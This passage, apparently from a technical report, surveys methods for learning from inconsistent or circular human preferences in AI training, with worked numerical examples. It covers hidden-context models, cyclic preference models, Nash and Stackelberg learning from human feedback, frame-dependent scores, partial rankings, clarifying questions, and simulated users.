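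In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are wealthy and don't need to hear about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the minority.

Their method estimates how much each option's score varies with the hidden context. In one version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

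P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's, people pick A 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Another version gives each option a probability for every score on a fixed list. Both versions need only ordinary comparisons. More data would not shrink the ranges to zero, because they describe real variation and not a shortage of answers.

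Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected that information was missing from the combined data without any input identifying what was missing.

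An assistant can choose the option with the highest average score or, more cautiously, the one with the best score at a low percentile. One experiment used the 1st percentile on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with a fixed list of scores preferred it 32% of the time when using the average and 13% when using the 1st percentile. It judged helpfulness equally well either way.

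The main weakness is that a wide range doesn't show why it is wide. An option someone has never thought about could get the same range as one they judge differently under two wordings. Scoring by a low percentile also penalises every option the person feels differently about from day to day, which could leave them with bland choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't always reveal even the average value of each option, because they show which option wins in each context but not by how much.

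For the person in the test case, the normal version can't produce a circle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The version with a list of scores can, as the fund manager's portfolios did, but its three rates still can't add up to more than 200%. The closest mixture of rankings puts A, B, C in that order 43% of the time, C, A, B 33%, and B, C, A 24%. It predicts rates of 76%, 67% and 57%, each within six points of the person's actual rate. That might be good enough for many purposes, even though the model is wrong about how the person chooses.

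### Models that can store a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, x and y, and

log-odds of A over B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

If every answer has a y of 1, this becomes x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If y varies, the formula can fit a circle. These values reproduce the test case exactly:

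| Option | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 1.5 − 0 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is a probability of 82%. The same calculation gives 73% for B over C and 62% for C over A. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the formula to an older generalisation of expected utility that also allows circular preferences.

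The training data are ordinary comparisons, but some of them have to form cycles, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The model reads each answer separately, so 100 answers take 100 runs, while a model that reads two answers together would need 4,950 runs to compare every pair.

Zhang and colleagues used ratings of answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness to build four sets of artificial cyclic preferences. Their model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model. This shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but because the cycles were artificial, it isn't evidence that people have them.

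The benefits for a language model trained with it are less clear. In one comparison, that model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 48% of the time, compared with 44% for one trained with a Bradley-Terry model. But its answers were longer, and after adjusting for length, its win rate was 38%, compared with 42% for the other model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a problem with this design. Picture three options at twelve, four and eight o'clock on a clock face, where each option beats whatever lies in the half-circle after it. They form a circle of preferences. A fourth option placed anywhere on the face can't beat all three, because no half-circle contains them all. Longer lists of numbers help, but no fixed length works for every possible circle. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

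log-odds of A over B = (r(A) − r(B)) + circular part

The circular part uses the formula from Zhang and colleagues. An answer with a high enough score r can now beat every answer in a circle. The least-squares split of the test case has this form.

Huang and colleagues tested this on sets of four answers in which one beat the other three, and those three beat one another in a circle. Their model learned faster than the older one and became more accurate. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the gains were small. With a two-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative, and with an eight-billion-parameter model it was 71.0%, compared with 70.1%.

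The split into a ranking and a circular part is also imperfect, because it requires the numbers in the circular part to average zero, and in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Some of the ranking may therefore have ended up in the circular part, so the size of that part is not a reliable measure of how inconsistent people are.

### Choosing from a circle

A model that stores a circle can predict someone's choices without identifying a best option. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a game in which two players each offer an answer and the one the person prefers wins. A policy is a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random. They look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

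best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π over π′)

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing policy alone. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for finding one. A developer first fits a model that takes two answers and predicts which will win, then searches for the equilibrium policy.

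In a circle of three, each option's share of the equilibrium is proportional to how far the comparison between the other two is from an even split. For the test case:

| Option | Comparison between the other two | Excess over 50% | Share of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B over C, 73% | 23 points | 34% |
| B | C over A, 62% | 12 points | 18% |
| C | A over B, 82% | 32 points | 47% |

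With these shares, a rival that always offers the same option wins exactly half the time. C is the only option that beats A, so it gets the largest share even though it has the lowest average win rate (45%, compared with 46% for B and 60% for A).

A trained assistant would probably use somewhat different shares. Munos and colleagues use win rates, but Zhang and colleagues train on log-odds, which would change the shares to 33%, 17% and 50%. Developers also usually penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that these penalties bias the result away from the true equilibrium.

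Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarization. A large language model chose summaries from one of their Nash policies over those from an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. The researchers caution that the two methods relied on different models of preference, so the result doesn't establish which method is better.

### Does randomising serve this person?

Munos and colleagues justify a random policy by pointing out that people's preferences differ. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have different preferences. With a single score, everyone gets the same answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one. A random policy gives each answer about a third of the time.

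That is a reason to vary answers between people, but it doesn't apply to one person with a circle. For that person, the equilibrium only limits how badly the assistant can lose to a rival:

| What the assistant offers | Strongest rival | How often the person prefers the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | C | 62% |
| Always B | A | 82% |
| Always C | B | 73% |
| The random policy | Any | 50% |

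This protection would help against someone who exploits the person by learning what the assistant offers and then offering something that beats it, but usually nobody is trying to do that. If the person compared the result of the random policy with A, they would prefer each half the time, so randomising is no better than always offering A. The protection also ends once the person sees the result. If the result is C, they would still choose B over it 73% of the time.

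Randomising may be harmless for small repeated choices such as lunch, but randomising a medical treatment would give the patient a decision with no reason behind it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly object to random answers where people need consistency and reliability.

In their alternative, the assistant commits to one answer and, if the user wants another, offers the one most likely to beat it. For the test case, it would offer A first, because A loses least often to its strongest rival, and then C. In an experiment with a small language model, a preference model favoured the second answer over the first 60.5% of the time. But with a larger language model, second answers scored 62% on a test of following checkable instructions, compared with 72% for first answers.

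Pásztor and colleagues designed this for a user with a stable ranking whose assistant learned from a varied population. When three answers form a circle, such a user will have seen their favourite by the third answer. Someone whose own preferences are circular could keep asking for improvements and go from A to C to B and back to A. An assistant that noticed this could stop and show all three answers together.

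The learner could also look for a better answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which three answers form a preference cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium is to always choose the fourth. For an assistant that can write new answers, searching for such an answer seems more useful than choosing at random among three that the person would readily exchange.

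### Scores that depend on the frame

If the hidden context is something a developer can record, the model can include it directly. A frame here means the wording, the order, the other options on offer or the method of asking. For each frame f,

log-odds of A over B in frame f = u(A, f) − u(B, f)

Letting an option's score depend on the question's framing requires records of how the developer asked each question, and comparisons of the same options in several frames. In the disease problem, the certain option would score 0.94 higher than the gamble when the question describes lives saved, and 1.27 lower when it describes deaths.

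To act, the assistant has to pick a frame or give each frame a weight w(f) and choose the option with the highest weighted total:

total for option a = sum over frames of w(f) × u(a, f)

With equal weights, the gamble comes out ahead by 0.16. With 60% of the weight on the wording about lives saved, the certain option comes out ahead by 0.06. The design's main weakness is that these weights can't be inferred from the choices, so someone has to decide how much each wording should count.

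Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of the trick prompts, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. The researchers could separate the two standards because they knew which instructions the raters had been given, but a developer would still have to decide when to apply each.

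Frames can explain the test case only if the mix of frames changes with the pair of options. If the mix were the same for every pair and each frame had its own Bradley-Terry scores, the overall rates would come from a mixture of rankings and could not add up to 2.17. The pair may set the frame. For example, comparing A with B might draw attention to price, while comparing B with C might draw attention to quality.

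A model that scores each pair of options separately would fit anyone with inconsistent preferences, but it would predict nothing about a new pair. To do that, it needs a rule that covers many pairs, such as the one followed by the employer in Tversky's example, who ignores small differences in test scores.

### Keeping only uncontradicted preferences

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that a person's wellbeing be judged using only the preferences that their choices never contradict. In the strict version,

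A ranks above B if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any frame

Every other pair of options stays unranked. An assistant can choose any option that isn't ranked below another available one. To apply the rule, it needs to observe people's choices from sets of different sizes and in many frames.

This partial ranking can't contain a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, the person could never choose any of them when all three were available, but they have to choose something.

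The rule is too strict for noisy choices. The person in the test case picks B over A 18% of the time, so the rule discards even their strongest preference and lets the assistant choose anything. A looser rule could keep preferences that hold at least 80% of the time, which would rank A above B and leave C unranked. Lowering the threshold to 70% would also rank B above C. That seems to put A above C, although the person chooses C over A 62% of the time.

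Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, offer a related statistical method. Their model is

log-odds of A over B = score gap + circular part + effect of recorded features of the pair

From this, they draw a graph with an arrow from one option to another only where the direction is credible, which limits the expected share of wrong arrows. They also rank the options, grouping those the data can't separate. They applied the method to two datasets on dominance among animals, so nobody yet knows how well it would describe a person's preferences.

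Dropping uncertain arrows can hide a circle. Suppose the person in the test case compares each pair 20 times, choosing A over B 16 times, B over C 15 times, and C over A 12 times. If we treat each pair separately and assume at the start that all rates are equally likely, the probabilities that these majorities reflect real tendencies are 99.6%, 98.7% and 81%. A graph limited to arrows with at least 95% probability would keep A over B and B over C but drop C over A, leaving what looks like an ordinary ranking with one comparison missing.

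The main weakness of a partial ranking is that it can only shrink as the assistant observes more frames. For the lung cancer patient, it would leave surgery and radiation unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude clearly mistaken choices, such as those made after misreading the options. This can restore some of the ranking, but someone has to judge which choices to exclude.

### Asking before acting

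An assistant can also decline to choose, ask again in other words, or show the person the conflict. A simple rule is to ask when

(q₁ − q₀) × L > c

where q₀ is the chance that the person would stand by the assistant's choice now, q₁ is the chance after asking, L is the cost of a wrong choice, and c is the cost of the question. In the test case, the person would stand by A over C 38% of the time. If a question would raise this to 80%, a wrong choice wastes 20 minutes, and the question takes one minute, asking saves 8.4 minutes on average at a cost of one. If the person is so undecided that asking would barely help, the assistant might do better to make a choice that is easy to reverse.

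To estimate these chances, the assistant needs to know how the person's answers respond to different follow-ups. Besides repeating a question, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording it to detect a preference formed on the spot, and changing the order of the options to reveal careless answers. They also cite evidence that survey results change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", so an assistant that always forces a choice would never learn that its user is undecided.

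The most useful question for the person in the test case may be which of the three options they want when all three are available. Someone whose pairwise choices form a circle may still have a firm choice from the full set. The assistant could also point out the circle and ask whether they want to change an answer. In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed their choices in 66% of such conflicts. That is encouraging evidence for showing people a conflict, but the experiment didn't test a learner that decides when to do so.

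The main weakness of asking is that every question also frames the choice, so the order in which the assistant lists the three options could determine the answer. Questions also take time, and a learner that never commits can avoid mistakes without being useful.

### Less tidy simulated people

A developer could train all of these designs using one kind of simulated person with several adjustable parts:

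log-odds of A over B = score gap + frame effect + circular part + session effect

For example, if a person's score gap is 0.5 in favour of A and the frame effect is +1 under one wording and −1 under another, they would choose A 82% of the time under the first wording and 38% under the second. The session effect would change between conversations but stay fixed within each one.

On some topics, the person should have no score gap at all. They could then say "I don't know" or, if the learner insisted, pick whichever option they saw first and keep to it for the rest of the session. Each design needs a different emphasis:

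| Design | Simulated people to include | What the learner should get right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of scores | People whose preferences change with a hidden mood | How much each option's value varies, as well as its average |
| Circular models | People with real circles, people with accidental ones, and people who prefer a fourth option to a whole circle | Choice rates for pairs left out of training |
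| Frame-dependent scores | People who answer in several recorded wordings | Choice rates in new combinations of wording and options |
| Partial ranking | People with some preferences that hold in every frame and others that reverse | Which preferences to keep |
| Asking | People who can be undecided, revise answers or lose patience | Good outcomes after subtracting the cost of questions |

Basic versions of some of these simulated people already exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equalled its number. Above 0.8, its value was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. Their method correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8. The four-answer sets of Huang and colleagues could help train a circular model.

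Developers should base the amounts of inconsistency they simulate on how inconsistent real people are when they answer the same questions repeatedly. When the options are paragraphs of text, this probably means making cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) rare.

Little evidence supports making some kinds of simulated people more inconsistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in measured inconsistency. The study's measure has flaws, but its results don't support a rule such as making older personas less consistent. It would be safer to draw the amount of inconsistency at random for each persona and topic.

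The training set should also include people who behave identically but want different things. For example, two people might respond to the disease problem in the same way, although one truly wants the certain option and the other truly wants the gamble. If the two kinds of people are equally common, a learner should give each preference a 50% chance.

A suitable penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true explanation. Suppose each of two explanations is true for half the people. A learner that always gave each one 50% would have an average penalty of 0.69 per person, while one that was always 99% sure of the same explanation would average 2.31. Most simulations reward confidence instead, because the designer's own assumption is always correct in them.

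Simulated people with inconsistent preferences can also mislead a learner. If they were all inconsistent in the same way, it would learn to expect that pattern from everyone, and if none had settled preferences, it would treat even firm preferences as uncertain. Developers should vary the kinds and sizes of inconsistency, include many people with stable rankings, and reserve some kinds of inconsistency for testing.
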